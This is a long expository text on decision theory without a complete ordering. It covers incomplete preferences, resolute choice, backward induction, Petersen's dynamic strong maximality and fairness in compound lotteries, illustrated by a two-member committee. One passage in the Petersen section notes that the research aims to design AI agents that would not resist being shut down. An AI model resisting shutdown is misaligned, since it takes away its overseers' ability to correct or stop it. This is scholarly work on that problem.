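The committee satisfies dynamic substitution as long as we count two options as equally good only when every member values them equally. If we replace A with another option worth (6,2), each plan in the tree is worth what it was before, so neither the unanimity rule nor E-admissibility would treat the new tree differently.

Preference gaps lack this property. In the committee's own tree, both A-minus and B are acceptable at the second square, but the plan to take A-minus is unacceptable at the first. If we treated this gap as a tie, replacing one move with the other would change whether the plan was acceptable, so the committee would violate dynamic substitution without any chance event.

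Seidenfeld's contrast between dropping ordering and dropping independence therefore depends on the difference between a gap and a tie. Hammond's definition of preference removes that difference, but it is worth keeping because the small-improvement test can reveal the gap in the committee's choices.

Seidenfeld's proof does not apply to the committee either, because the proof's third step treats any two plans acceptable from the same set as equally good. So dropping ordering avoids the particular incoherence Seidenfeld described, but the committee may still take A-minus after passing up A.

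### Backward induction without an ordering

An agent can also work backwards through whole plans. Starting at the ends of the tree, it discards unacceptable plans at each node, combines the remaining plans at the node before, and applies the same rule again. Huntley and Troffaes asked when this *backward induction* leaves exactly the plans that the agent would accept if it compared all of them at the start. They prove that it does so in every tree if and only if the agent's choice function meets four conditions:

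- *Contraction*, the condition that Sen called alpha, says that an acceptable option remains acceptable when the menu gets smaller.
- *Omission* says that removing unacceptable options from a menu does not change which of the others are acceptable.
- *Backward mixture* says that if all the gambles in a set are altered to give the same rewards outside some event, those that are then acceptable must come from gambles that were acceptable given the event.
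- *Backward conditioning* is a weaker form of the conditioning property that subtree perfectness requires. It has to hold only where the gamble already known to be acceptable could be part of an acceptable larger plan.

For a committee whose members share known probabilities, backward mixture takes the form

$$C\big(\alpha F+(1-\alpha)\nu\big)\subseteq \alpha\,C(F)+(1-\alpha)\nu$$

where every lottery in F is mixed with the same lottery ν. None of the four conditions requires a complete ordering. If we want only the continuation of every acceptable plan to be acceptable in each subtree it reaches, the omission condition is unnecessary too.

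Backward conditioning causes no trouble for the rules below, provided that each member judges gambles by expected utility and gives every event in the tree a positive probability. The other conditions separate them:

| Committee rule | Complete ordering | Contraction | Omission | Backward mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E-admissibility | no | yes | yes | yes |
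| Highest total with equal weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Highest value for the worse-off member | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Most points for rank | no | no | no | yes |

The unanimity rule satisfies omission because any option it excludes is worse for both members than some option it accepts, and that accepted option remains on the menu when excluded options are removed. Under E-admissibility, every weighting has a best option among the acceptable ones, so removing excluded options cannot make another excluded option best. Both rules satisfy backward mixture because mixing every option with the same lottery preserves each member's ranking and the ranking under each weighting.

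Choosing the option with the highest value for the worse-off member gives a complete ordering, but it violates independence and fails in the following tree, where two rules without an ordering succeed. Suppose heads leads to a choice between A and D, and tails gives B. After heads, the rule selects D, because D gives the worse-off member 3 and A gives only 2. Before the toss, the plan to take A is worth (4,4) and the plan to take D is worth (2.5,4.5), so the rule selects the plan with A. But backward induction has already discarded that plan, because the rule would select D after heads.

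Another method gives each option points according to where each member ranks it. With A, A-minus and B available, a member's favourite gets two points and the next gets one. A wins with three points, B has two and A-minus has one. Removing the unacceptable A-minus makes A and B tie. Suppose the tree offers B at the first square and A or A-minus at the second. Backward induction removes A-minus early and then accepts both A and B, whereas comparing all three at the start leaves only A. The method can also violate contraction, but this requires a larger menu.

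Levi's full theory can violate contraction. According to Schervish and colleagues, Levi uses E-admissibility only as a first test and then applies others, including one for security. Suppose the committee measures security by what the worse-off member gets. From A, B and D, it accepts A and B, because D fails the first test and A and B are equally secure. If B is removed, D passes the first test and is more secure than A, so the committee accepts only D. The good results for E-admissibility therefore do not hold for every way of choosing among the options it accepts.

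Even when all four conditions hold, backward induction finds acceptable plans but does not ensure that the agent carries them out. In the committee's tree, A-minus becomes acceptable again once the committee has passed up A. Huntley and Troffaes point out that an agent follows such a plan only through its own resolve, unless it can instruct others in advance to carry it out.

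## Letting forgone options count: rejecting subtree consistency

At the second decision node, the committee has just passed up A, which both members prefer to A-minus. If it keeps a record of its choices and lets this one count, it has a reason to refuse A-minus, and it takes B.

We can turn this into a rule for any tree without chance nodes. The committee first works out what it would accept if every result in the tree were available at once. At each square, it then accepts only the moves that keep at least one of those results within reach:

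$$\beta(T,n)=\{\,n' : F(T(n'))\cap C(F(T))\neq\emptyset\,\}$$

An agent with an ordering can follow almost the same rule as the committee, but it uses C(F(T(n))), its choice from what is feasible now, where the committee uses C(F(T)), its choice from what was feasible at the start.

In the committee's tree, C(F(T)) is {A, B}. The committee accepts both moves at the first square, because taking A secures A and moving on keeps B within reach. At the second square it accepts only B. It can therefore end up with A or B, as Hammond's consequentialism requires, and only subtree consistency fails. If n₂ is the second square and we name each move by the option it leads to, then

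$$\beta(T,n_2)=\{B\}\qquad\text{but}\qquad\beta(T(n_2),n_2)=\{A^-,B\}$$

The rule satisfies Hammond's consequentialism in every tree without chance nodes. Every move towards a result that was acceptable at the start is itself acceptable, so acceptable moves can lead to any of those results, and no sequence of acceptable moves ends in any other result. If a mistake takes the committee to a decision node from which it can reach none of those results, the rule permits no move, so it needs an added provision that the committee then apply the unanimity rule afresh.

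### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

The committee's behaviour is a form of resolute choice. But once a plan is under way, the later self has to act, and it is not obvious why that self should obey the earlier one.

McClennen answers that one person's present and future selves can reach a cooperative arrangement. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, takes up this idea and shows with an example what the selves can gain from cooperating. In the example, a person who dislikes betting on unknown chances faces Ellsberg's urn, where the chance of red is known to be 1/3 but the chances of black and yellow are unknown. The example also includes small bonuses, which we can set at $1 and $2.

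At the first square, this person can go down or up. Going down gives $1 for certain, plus a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the bet is 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls. Going up leads to the coin toss and then to a choice of bets. After heads, the person can take a bet that pays $100 on red, or $2 for certain plus a bet that pays $100 on black. After tails, the choice is the same, with yellow in place of black.

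The plan "go up, then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails" always pays $1 more than going down. But once the coin has landed, the person would rather bet on red, whose chance is known, and forgo the $2. A sophisticated chooser predicts this, so to them going up is worth a 1/3 chance of $100, and going down is worth the same plus $1. They therefore go down and get $1 less than the plan would have paid. A resolute chooser goes up and keeps to the plan.

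Jaffray then changes the tree but keeps the square after heads the same. The bet after tails is now on black instead of yellow, and going down pays nothing. Betting on black both times would leave the overall chance unknown, so the best plan is likely to be red both times, and the resolute chooser bets on red after heads. The same subtree leads to different choices in the two trees, which violates subtree consistency.

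Game theorists have reason to doubt such cooperation, because sophisticated choice is the stable outcome when each self does what is best for itself, given what later selves will do. Jaffray replies that the selves of one person share some of their interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other. This reply fits the committee well, because its members and their utilities are the same at both squares and only the remaining options have changed.

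### How much cooperation a plan needs

The weakest arrangement Jaffray considers is *justifiable choice*. Each self promises only that every move it makes will belong to at least one plan that is not pointwise dominated.

This promise protects the agent from money pumps. Paying a fee to return to an earlier position is never part of an undominated plan, because an agent that refuses to pay has the same opportunities and keeps the fee. For similar reasons, the agent never pays to avoid information. A similar promise is enough to keep the committee from ending up with A-minus, because no acceptable plan in its tree ends there.

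Checking that each move belongs to an acceptable plan is not enough when chance intervenes. In the earlier tree, the committee chooses between A and the compromise D = (3,3) if a coin lands heads, and between B and D if it lands tails. Taking D after heads is part of the acceptable plan that takes B after tails, and taking D after tails is part of the acceptable plan that takes A after heads. A committee that checks each move separately can therefore allow itself to take D whichever way the coin lands, which is the one plan it rejected at the start. Jaffray constructs a more elaborate example of the same failure, in which every move is justifiable but the moves together form a dominated plan.

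The unanimity rule also conflicts with Hammond's consequentialism in the coin-toss tree, even after the committee has given up subtree consistency. The committee accepts every plan except choosing D both times, but a behaviour rule lists acceptable moves separately at each square. If the rule permits all four moves, it permits D both times, and if it forbids any of them, it rules out at least one plan that the committee accepts. To avoid the conflict, the committee has to settle on one complete plan and remember it. If it settles on the same result whenever the feasible set is the same, it satisfies Hammond's consequentialism, but its choice set then has only one member.

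Jaffray's procedure for *unlimited cooperation* finds such a plan:

1. Choose several sets of positive weights for the possible events. For each set, use backward induction to find the plan with the highest weighted payoff. All these plans are undominated.
2. Work back from the ends of the tree, considering only continuations that belong to one of these plans.
3. At each square, let the current self tentatively select the continuation it likes best by its own standards. An earlier self may later replace it with another candidate.
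4. At the first square, select the best of the complete plans that remain. It is one of the original plans, so it is undominated.

A committee could do the same by putting positive weights on its members. In the coin-toss tree, a committee with equal weights selects the plan of A after heads and B after tails. If the first member has nine times the second's weight, the committee plans A after heads and D after tails, and if the weights are reversed, it plans D after heads and B after tails. No positive weights would lead it to plan D after both heads and tails.

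Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect a later self to accept any candidate plan, however unattractive. Under *limited cooperation*, each self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed margin of the best continuation that self knows it can enforce. The procedure can then fail, because every candidate plan may be unacceptable to at least one self.

### The holiday puzzle

In 2015 the philosopher Brian Hedden devised a puzzle that reduces the committee's problem to a choice between two holidays. Seamus Bradley builds a solution around it in *Pick the sugar*. On Monday you see two boxes, one containing tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a scuba-diving trip. You must put $50 in one of them. On Tuesday you take one box. You know all this from the start. You cannot compare the two holidays, and adding $50 to either one does not change that.

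Suppose you put the $50 in the scuba box. On Tuesday you choose between scuba with $50 and the safari without it, and you have no preference between them. Yet taking the safari looks foolish, because you could have put the money in the safari box and had the same holiday and $50.

The committee can face the same puzzle if its first member favours the safari and its second favours scuba:

| Box taken on Tuesday | Money in the safari box | Money in the scuba box |
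|---|---|---|
| Safari | A = (6,2) | A-minus = (5,1) |
| Scuba | B-minus = (1,5) | B = (2,6) |

After the money goes in the scuba box, the committee chooses between A-minus and B, just as it does at the second square of its own tree.

Bradley finds three plausible claims here that cannot all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible if the agent prefers no available option to it.
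- Taking the box without the money is impermissible.

Hedden seems to favour giving up the last claim. Adam Elga and Martin Peterson reject the first. Bradley rejects the middle one, so whether an option is permissible can depend on something the agent's preferences don't settle.

To explain why the trouble arises, Bradley imagines an agent's incomplete preferences as a group of *avatars*, each with one of the complete rankings that the agent could adopt. On Monday every avatar agrees that the agent should not end up with the safari and no money, since the safari with $50 is better. Once the money is in the scuba box, they no longer agree. The avatars who wanted the money in the safari box now want the plain safari, because it is the best result they can still get. The first member of the committee is in the same position. That member never aimed for A-minus, but once A is gone, A-minus beats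 B by 5 to 2.

Bradley's solution distinguishes choosing from picking. A shopper who wants one of two identical tins of soup has no reason to choose one over the other, and just picks one. Bradley holds that an agent with a preference gap also has to pick, and that the rational way to do so is to pick so that the whole sequence of choices makes sense. On this view, putting the money in the scuba box commits you to taking that box.

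An agent can have such a commitment without having made a plan. Asserting something commits you to its logical consequences, including those you have not thought of, and Bradley thinks that actions can commit an agent just as automatically. This helps answer an objection from Peterson, who pointed out that a plan is no use to somebody who did not foresee Tuesday's choice when they put the money in the box.

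Another solution, which Bradley attributes to Sarah Moss, is for the agent to identify with one of the complete rankings and keep to it. When the committee passes up A, it would adopt a weighting under which B is best, and would then prefer B to A-minus. Bradley objects that this makes a single choice change the agent's attitudes too much. This solution also rules out compromises such as D, which may be sensible even when no weighting makes them best.

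Bradley argues that an agent who picks this way, and whose preferences stay the same, never ends up with a result it likes less than another it could have had. The argument covers cases like the holiday puzzle, where every option the agent might pick is best for some avatar. Bradley leaves a more general proof to later work.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more formal rule for the same purpose. Elliott Thornley had proposed designing AI agents with preference gaps so that they would not resist being shut down, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that such gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. Petersen set out to prove that agents with preference gaps can avoid such strategies.

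The rule builds on *strong maximality*, which Richard Bradley proposed in the 2015 paper on Suzumura consistency. An agent first removes every option that it likes less than another available option. It then removes any option it finds exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. If the agent is indifferent between x and y and prefers z to y, but has no preference between x and z, the usual rule for incomplete preferences permits x and z, while strong maximality permits only z. The committee never faces this situation, because if both members value x and y equally and like z better than y, they also like z better than x. Strong maximality is therefore the same as the unanimity rule for the committee.

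Petersen's *dynamic strong maximality*, or DSM, adds a test that looks backwards. A plan is permissible at a node if it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and if no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier. Let M(n₀) contain the plans that are strongly maximal at the start, and M(n) those that are strongly maximal at a later square n. For the committee, we can write the permissible plans at n as

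$$D(n)=\begin{cases}M(n)\cap M(n_0) & \text{if any plan is in both sets}\\[4pt] M(n) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If we name each plan by its result, M(n₀) is {A, B} and M(n₂) is {A-minus, B}, so only B is permissible at the second square. The lower line specifies what the committee should do after a slip.

Petersen distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An *unexploitable* agent is never compelled by its preferences to accept a sure loss. When there is no uncertainty, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences can meet this standard by following strong maximality, even if it never looks ahead. An *opportunistic* agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. A committee that uses only the unanimity rule is not opportunistic, because it may pass up A and then take A-minus.

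DSM makes the agent opportunistic. In trees without uncertainty, Petersen proves that an agent who re-evaluates its plans at every node with DSM can reach all the results that were strongly maximal at the start and no others. For the committee, the set of reachable results is again {A, B}.

Petersen extends the result to uncertain events whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do after them. A version that uses backward induction does not need that condition. An agent that follows DSM in trees with chance nodes must still keep track of complete plans, because a committee that tested D separately after heads and after tails would find nothing wrong with it in either case.

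According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen's later article *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents of this kind whose preferences are transitive. Petersen also argues that DSM does not make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, which is a separate question from whether the agent avoids A-minus.

### When only the subtree is left

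All these methods face the objection that an option the committee can no longer choose shouldn't settle what it does next. At the second square, A is no longer available. The committee has to choose between A-minus and B, and its preferences don't favour either.

Hammond's claim that subtree consistency is almost a tautology rests on a similar thought. At the second square, the committee faces only the subtree, so what it does "in the larger tree" and what it does "in the subtree" look like two descriptions of one event. Hammond (2024), in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees*, builds this into the definition of behaviour, on which an agent acts only at the first node of the tree ahead of it. To specify what the agent does at a later node, Hammond removes everything that does not follow that node and treats the node as the start of a new tree. In the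 earlier paper on ethics, Hammond remarks that people can usually change their minds later, because few decisions irrevocably commit them to a strategy.

Subtree consistency is not a tautology, because the committee that keeps minutes violates it. Suppose two committees with identical members are each choosing between A-minus and B. One has just declined A, and the other never had the chance to take it. They face the same subtree, but the first can insist on B while the second accepts either option. Hammond's definition rules this out by specifying behaviour without reference to the past, but it does not show that the committees have to behave alike.

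The serious claim is that they ought to behave alike, because their remaining options are the same. Elga objects to planning on these grounds, arguing that what rationality requires on Tuesday should not depend on whether Tuesday's choice was once part of a larger problem, unless the agent's preferences have changed. Hedden defends a broader view, *time-slice rationality*, which holds that what one should rationally do now depends only on one's present state of mind. A resolute agent can escape a money pump by keeping to a plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), which defends all the expected-utility axioms, includes a chapter against resolute choice.

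Hedden's view does not by itself prevent the committee from refusing A-minus, because the committee remembers declining A, and that memory is part of its present state of mind. The critic must also claim that only present preferences may affect a rational choice. A defender of the committee could try to satisfy that claim by writing "after declining A" into the consequences, but there is a more direct reply.

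### Keeping a plan that no preference opposes

An agent with a gap has no preference against keeping to its plan. The committee can take B at the second square without giving up anything that it prefers to B. This holds for every plan that the unanimity rule accepts, provided that the members maximise expected utility. Suppose a plan reaches some square with positive probability p, that its continuation from there is worth cᵢ to member i, and that the rest of the plan contributes rᵢ. If another continuation were worth more to every member, say dᵢ, then

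$$p\,d_i+r_i \;>\; p\,c_i+r_i\quad\text{for every member } i$$

Everybody would then have preferred the plan with the other continuation from the start, and the committee would not have accepted the original.

The calculation does not work for someone with Allais-type preferences, because the value they give a plan is not a sum of this kind. In the common-ratio tree, their plan is to take the gamble, but they prefer the sure $3,000 once they have won the draw. Other resolute choosers are in the same position:

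| Agent | What the plan requires | What the agent prefers by then |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-taker who has started | stop | go on |
| Allais-type chooser who has won the draw | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |
| Jaffray's bettor after heads | bet on black | bet on red |
| Committee that has passed up A | B | no preference |

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, quoted by Bradley, object that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil a plan seems to defy the notion of preference. If keeping one's word matters to an agent, they say, its preferences should already reflect that. This objection is hard to answer for the first three agents, because each has to turn down something it now prefers. It has no force against the committee, which does not act against any of its own preferences. The committee also does not need the margin of sacrifice in Jaffray's limited cooperation.

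Rabinowicz made a similar point about ties, where an agent can follow its plan as long as it has no positive reason to depart from it. But abandoning the plan at a gap can matter in a way that it doesn't at a tie, because the committee may end up with A-minus.

The critic can answer that having no reason to abandon a plan is not a reason to keep it. Bradley responds that the agent has to pick something on Tuesday, so it may as well follow a policy that works well in general. Similarly, a policy of regular exercise does you good even if you have no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday. Bradley's response shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid A-minus without ever acting against those preferences. It gives less support to the claim that a committee that takes A-minus is irrational, since by then the committee does not prefer B to A-minus. Hedden can accept everything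 Bradley says about the policy and still hold that taking either box is permissible.

A committee also differs from one person with mixed feelings. The committee does not prefer A-minus to B, but its first member does, because A-minus gives that member 5 and B gives 2. The second member can point out that at the first square they both rejected every plan that ended in A-minus. The first can reply that they did so only because A was still available. Keeping to the plan therefore requires no sacrifice from the committee as an agent, but it leaves the first member with 3 units less than A-minus would give.

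## Fair chances, compound lotteries and what counts as a consequence

Even a committee without preference gaps can conflict with Hammond's theorem if it cares about how its members share a risk. Suppose its two members have one concert ticket, which they cannot divide or sell. Whoever gets the ticket has a payoff of 1, and the other has 0. The committee can give the ticket to the first member (1,0), give it to the second (0,1), or toss a fair coin.

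In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory, which adds up everyone's utilities and so ranks all three options equally. Bradley and Stefánsson note that many people would prefer the coin toss, because only the toss gives both parties a chance.

### The product rule

The committee can express this preference by maximising the product of its members' expected utilities, a rule familiar from John Nash's theory of bargaining:

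$$V(\lambda)=E_\lambda[u_1]\times E_\lambda[u_2]$$

Giving the ticket to either member scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the coin toss scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Since every lottery gets a score, the committee has a complete and transitive ranking.

But the ranking violates independence. The committee is indifferent between (1,0) and (0,1), so independence requires it to remain indifferent if we mix each of them, half and half, with (0,1). The first mixture is the fair coin toss, worth 1/4, while the second is still (0,1), worth 0.

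Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that raising somebody's chance of a good from 0 to 1/2 matters more than raising it from 1/2 to 1. They think rationality permits this attitude but does not require it.

### A second toss

Suppose the committee tosses the coin. If it lands tails, the second member gets the ticket. If it lands heads, the committee reaches a square where it can either give the ticket to the first member or toss again.

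| Move after heads | First member's overall chance | Second member's overall chance | Product before the first toss | Product after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the ticket to the first member | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/4 |

Before the first toss, the committee prefers to plan on accepting the result. Once the coin has landed heads, the same rule favours another toss. Subtree consistency requires the committee to toss again, as it would if the tree began at that choice. Hammond's consequentialism requires it to give the ticket to the first member, because it would choose the even lottery if offered the two lotteries directly.

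Allowing a second toss after tails as well would make the overall chances even again but would not remove the problem. After the second toss the committee would want a third, and so on for as long as tossing was possible. At the last square it can only give the ticket to one member or the other. Both moves then score 0, so the committee finds both acceptable, whatever the coin showed. It may give the ticket to the same member after heads and after tails, a plan that scored 0 at the start.

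### Valuing each branch after the toss

The committee can avoid this conflict by rejecting reduction. It applies the product rule to what remains on each branch after the first toss, then averages the results. In the tree above, accepting the result is worth 0 on both branches, so its average is 0. Tossing again is worth 1/4 after heads and 0 after tails, for an average of 1/8. The committee therefore plans to toss again after heads, and does so.

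This keeps both subtree consistency and dynamic consistency. But an even lottery is now worth 1/4 if it comes in one stage, and 0 if the committee learns who will get the ticket before the last stage begins. The committee would still choose the even lottery over the 1/4–3/4 lottery if both came in one stage, so it violates Hammond's consequentialism.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend giving up reduction in Allais's problem. The person in the common-ratio tree takes the sure $3,000 after winning the draw but prefers the 20% ticket to the 25% ticket. If they want to eliminate risk, or the regret of having turned down a sure gain, they can do so at the square after the draw but not by choosing between the tickets. So it makes sense for them to plan on the sure amount in the tree and to choose the riskier ticket outside it.

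They treat bets on Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls similarly. Suppose somebody learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing a bet:

| Bet | Chance of winning at the start | Chance after learning that the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | between 1/3 and 1 |
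| Black or yellow | 2/3 | between 0 and 2/3 |

At the start, a person who prefers known chances has a reason to bet on red in the first pair and on "black or yellow" in the second. After the news, neither bet has a known chance, and the two pairs offer identical prospects. The person can foresee this, so they can reasonably choose differently in the tree than in a one-stage choice. Bradley and Stefánsson take this point from Hill (2020), who argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict with theories of this kind.

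### The order of two coins

An agent who rejects reduction gives up a rule for multiplying probabilities and also lets the timing of an irrelevant event affect a lottery's value. Suppose a penny decides who gets the ticket, and somebody also tosses a dime that has no effect on anything. The order of the tosses should not matter to anyone, but if the penny lands first, each branch has a certain winner and the average value is 0. If the dime lands first, each branch still contains an even lottery and the average value is 1/4.

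Sarin and Wakker, in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, prove that an agent who ranks everything must satisfy independence if it folds back its trees and treats consecutive chance nodes as interchangeable. An agent *folds back* a tree by replacing each later node with the value of what follows it. The proof assumes continuity and that more of a good outcome is always better, but it does not require given probabilities or Hammond's unlimited supply of trees.

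In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profits depend on the weather and the size of the crowd. If the weather comes first in the tree, folding back requires the vendor to compare profits in warm weather without considering profits in cold weather. If the crowd comes first, the vendor must compare profits from a big crowd without considering those from a small one. By a theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman, an agent who can separate events in both these ways must be able to separate every event in the tree, which gives the sure-thing principle.

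Sarin and Wakker consider it very reasonable to ignore the order of consecutive chance nodes, since it may depend only on how an analyst drew the tree. The committee could agree, and treat chance nodes as one lottery whenever no choice comes between them. The dime would then make no difference. The position of the choices would still matter, as Bradley and Stefánsson's defence requires, because that defence depends on what an agent knows when it chooses.

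Diamond's case raises a more serious problem. If the committee can still choose after the coin has landed, the toss adds nothing to the committee's score. A committee that folds back would therefore pay to give up its later choice, or to avoid learning the result until it had decided who would get the ticket on heads and who on tails.

Bradley and Stefánsson do not recommend rejecting reduction here. They imagine somebody who can either give a good to one person or toss a coin between two others, which would slightly reduce the benefit to whoever receives it. Once the coin has landed, it would be more efficient to give the good to the first person. Anyone who foresees this will not toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find this conclusion too pessimistic, because people successfully use coins to treat each other fairly, even though they could go back on the result.

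But people do sometimes go back on an allocation they chose to give even chances. In an experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues 2018), subjects divide lottery tickets between equally deserving recipients. Suppose one household already holds ten red tickets, and a subject must allocate ten blue ones. Most people give all the blue tickets to the other household, so that each has an even chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and can reallocate the blue tickets, most split them equally. This gives the first household a 75% chance overall, counting the chance that a red ticket wins.

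These subjects might be failing to follow their own plans, or they might think that each allocation should be fair at the time they make it. To find out, Andreoni and colleagues let them commit in advance. About 40% strictly preferred commitment and about 30% preferred flexibility, which seems to favour the first explanation. However, subjects who tended to reallocate were more likely to want flexibility. When the experimenters asked for complete plans in advance, many subjects gave instructions to even out the chances again after the news. This supports the second explanation, since a person who saw reallocating as a lapse would not plan to do it. Like the committee that folds back, these subjects choose consistently over time but treat a tree differently from its one-stage equivalent.

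### Having had a chance

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She prefers tossing a coin to giving either child the treat outright. Abby wins the toss. In Andreoni and colleagues' retelling, Ben then points out that their mother should toss again, by her own preferences. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

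In her answer, the mother treats the first toss as still relevant, although it is over. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, a 1990 article that quotes Machina, reports his argument that attempts to show such agents inconsistent assume a dynamic version of the separability those agents reject. Ben makes this assumption when he evaluates the remaining choice as if nothing had happened before it.

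Bradley and Stefánsson explain why the past toss can matter. If an even chance is valuable in itself, both children have already benefited from the toss, however it landed. A second toss would raise Ben's overall chance to 3/4 and cut Abby's to 1/4, destroying part of that benefit. The mother therefore has a reason to keep to the result even after she knows it. She can foresee this, so she can adopt the plan at the start and carry it out without acting against her later preferences. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention the compatible explanation that Abby owns the treat once she has won it.

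*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related argument about attitudes to uncertain prospects in general. If an agent values some prospects in their own right, and not only for their possible outcomes, its behaviour over a sequence of choices does not show that it is irrational.

Whether the mother violates Hammond's subtree consistency depends on what counts as a consequence. If consequences include only who gets the treat, she violates it, because she would toss a coin at the same square if there had been no earlier toss. If they also include the chances each child had, "Abby gets the treat after an even chance" is a different consequence from "Abby gets the treat". The square after the toss then differs from a new choice about who gets the treat, and the mother need not treat the two alike.

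The enlarged description also restores expected utility. We can give each consequence a value equal to the product of the members' overall chances. Every path is then worth 1/4 if the committee accepts the result and 3/16 if it tosses again after heads, so the committee prefers to accept the result both before and after the first toss.

### Consequences that depend on what would have happened

This solution does not quite fit into a decision tree. Consider the path on which the first toss lands tails and the second member gets the ticket at once:

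| What the committee would have done after heads | Second member's overall chance | Value of the tails path |
|---|---|---|
| Give the ticket to the first member | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Toss again | 3/4 | 3/16 |

The coin lands the same way in both rows, and the committee never makes a choice on this path. But the consequence differs, because it depends on what the committee would have done if the coin had landed heads. Each path in Hammond's trees ends in only one consequence, so the trees cannot represent this difference.

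Beckmann, in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (2005), calls fairness of this kind a modal property, one that depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. Beckmann is responding to Verbeek, who argued in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* (2001) that consequentialism is incompatible with outcome descriptions that refer to fairness. Verbeek holds that consequentialism is purely forward-looking and so excludes fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, and concludes that consequentialism is unacceptable as a requirement of rationality.

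Beckmann replies that Verbeek changes the mother's problem partway through. In the original problem, the mother gives the treat to one child or the other, or lets a coin decide, and we can describe the results of the toss as fair. If she can choose again after the coin lands, that description may be false, so the second tree does not offer the same consequences as the first.

That answers Verbeek's objection that the two trees must be equivalent. But Beckmann's method guarantees a fair draw only if no one can undo the result after the toss, and Ben's challenge arises because their mother still can.

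*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea 2025) offers a more flexible framework, which assigns consequences to combinations of strategies instead of to the ends of paths. Suppose you are about to walk out of a discussion with your friend Barbara. You might slam the door if you believe she would have started shouting had you stayed, but leave calmly if you believe she would not. Your preferences then depend on what Barbara would have done, even though she never does it. Under this framework, if we treat the coin as another player, the tails path can have both of the values in the table.

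Perea also distinguishes two versions of consequentialism. In the preference-based version, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on the probability each strategy assigns to each consequence. In the utility-based version, the player also assigns utilities to consequences and maximises their expected value. If the consequences include only who gets the ticket, the committee's product rule still satisfies the preference-based version, but it fails the utility-based one because no utilities for the two possible winners could make a coin toss between them better than giving the ticket to either one outright.

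Even players whose preferences over strategies have an expected-utility representation can satisfy the weaker version without satisfying the stronger one, as one player does in a three-player game that Perea constructs. The two versions are equivalent for such players if none of their strategies is weakly dominated and everyone observes all past moves. However, Perea assumes a complete and transitive ranking of strategies for each belief about the other players, so the framework gives no new argument for Hammond's ordering.

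### Can everything go into the consequences?

Hammond is happy to define consequences broadly. If someone objects that an act's value also depends on rights, on who performs it or on anything else, Hammond adds the missing feature to the consequences. Consequences can also include an earlier resolution and whether the agent kept it. Hammond accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology until we specify what may count as a consequence, and would prefer to debate that question.

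The committee with preference gaps can try the same remedy by marking an option whenever the tree also contains something that both members like better. A-minus then becomes A-minus*, meaning "A-minus when A was available". In the problematic tree, the second square offers A-minus* and B. Because A-minus and A-minus* are different consequences, the committee can accept only B there and still accept both A-minus and B when A was never available.

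Unrestricted domain undermines this solution. If A-minus* is a consequence, the behaviour rule must cover a tree with a single square offering only A-minus* and B, even though no path in that tree leads to A. It must also cover the original tree with A-minus left unmarked, even though the committee has just passed up A. In this second tree, Hammond's two other premises conflict exactly as before.

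Leonard Savage's theory has a similar difficulty. It requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, a requirement John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. Beckmann considers a marriage proposal in which the state is the woman's reply. The theory then requires preferences over assignments that include one where she refuses and the outcome is marriage. Savage conceded the problem in correspondence with the economist Robert Aumann in 1971, and described fitting real decisions to the theory as an art.

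Beckmann finds the same assumption in Hammond's theory. It would require a mother to consider a tree in which Abby is certain to get the treat "by a fair draw", although a draw that only Abby can win is not fair. Unrestricted domain covers only logically possible trees, so it is reasonable to exclude trees like this one, whose labels contradict their paths.

### What remains of the theorem

Once we exclude such trees, the premises no longer imply an ordering. The proof compared a pair at the second square with the same pair on its own. With accurate labels, this comparison is possible only if the marks on the pair are correct in both places, so the better option that justifies a mark must be available in the subtree as well as in the larger tree.

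Let F be the larger tree's feasible set and G the subtree's. If the marks are correct in both trees, an option in G has something better for both members in F exactly when it has something better for both in G. Under the unanimity rule, therefore,

$$C(G)=C(F)\cap G$$

The committee can therefore satisfy Hammond's consequentialism and subtree consistency in all the remaining trees without chance nodes by keeping at least one initially acceptable result within reach. Subtree consistency no longer applies at the second square of the troublesome tree, because the subtree there would have a false label if it stood alone.

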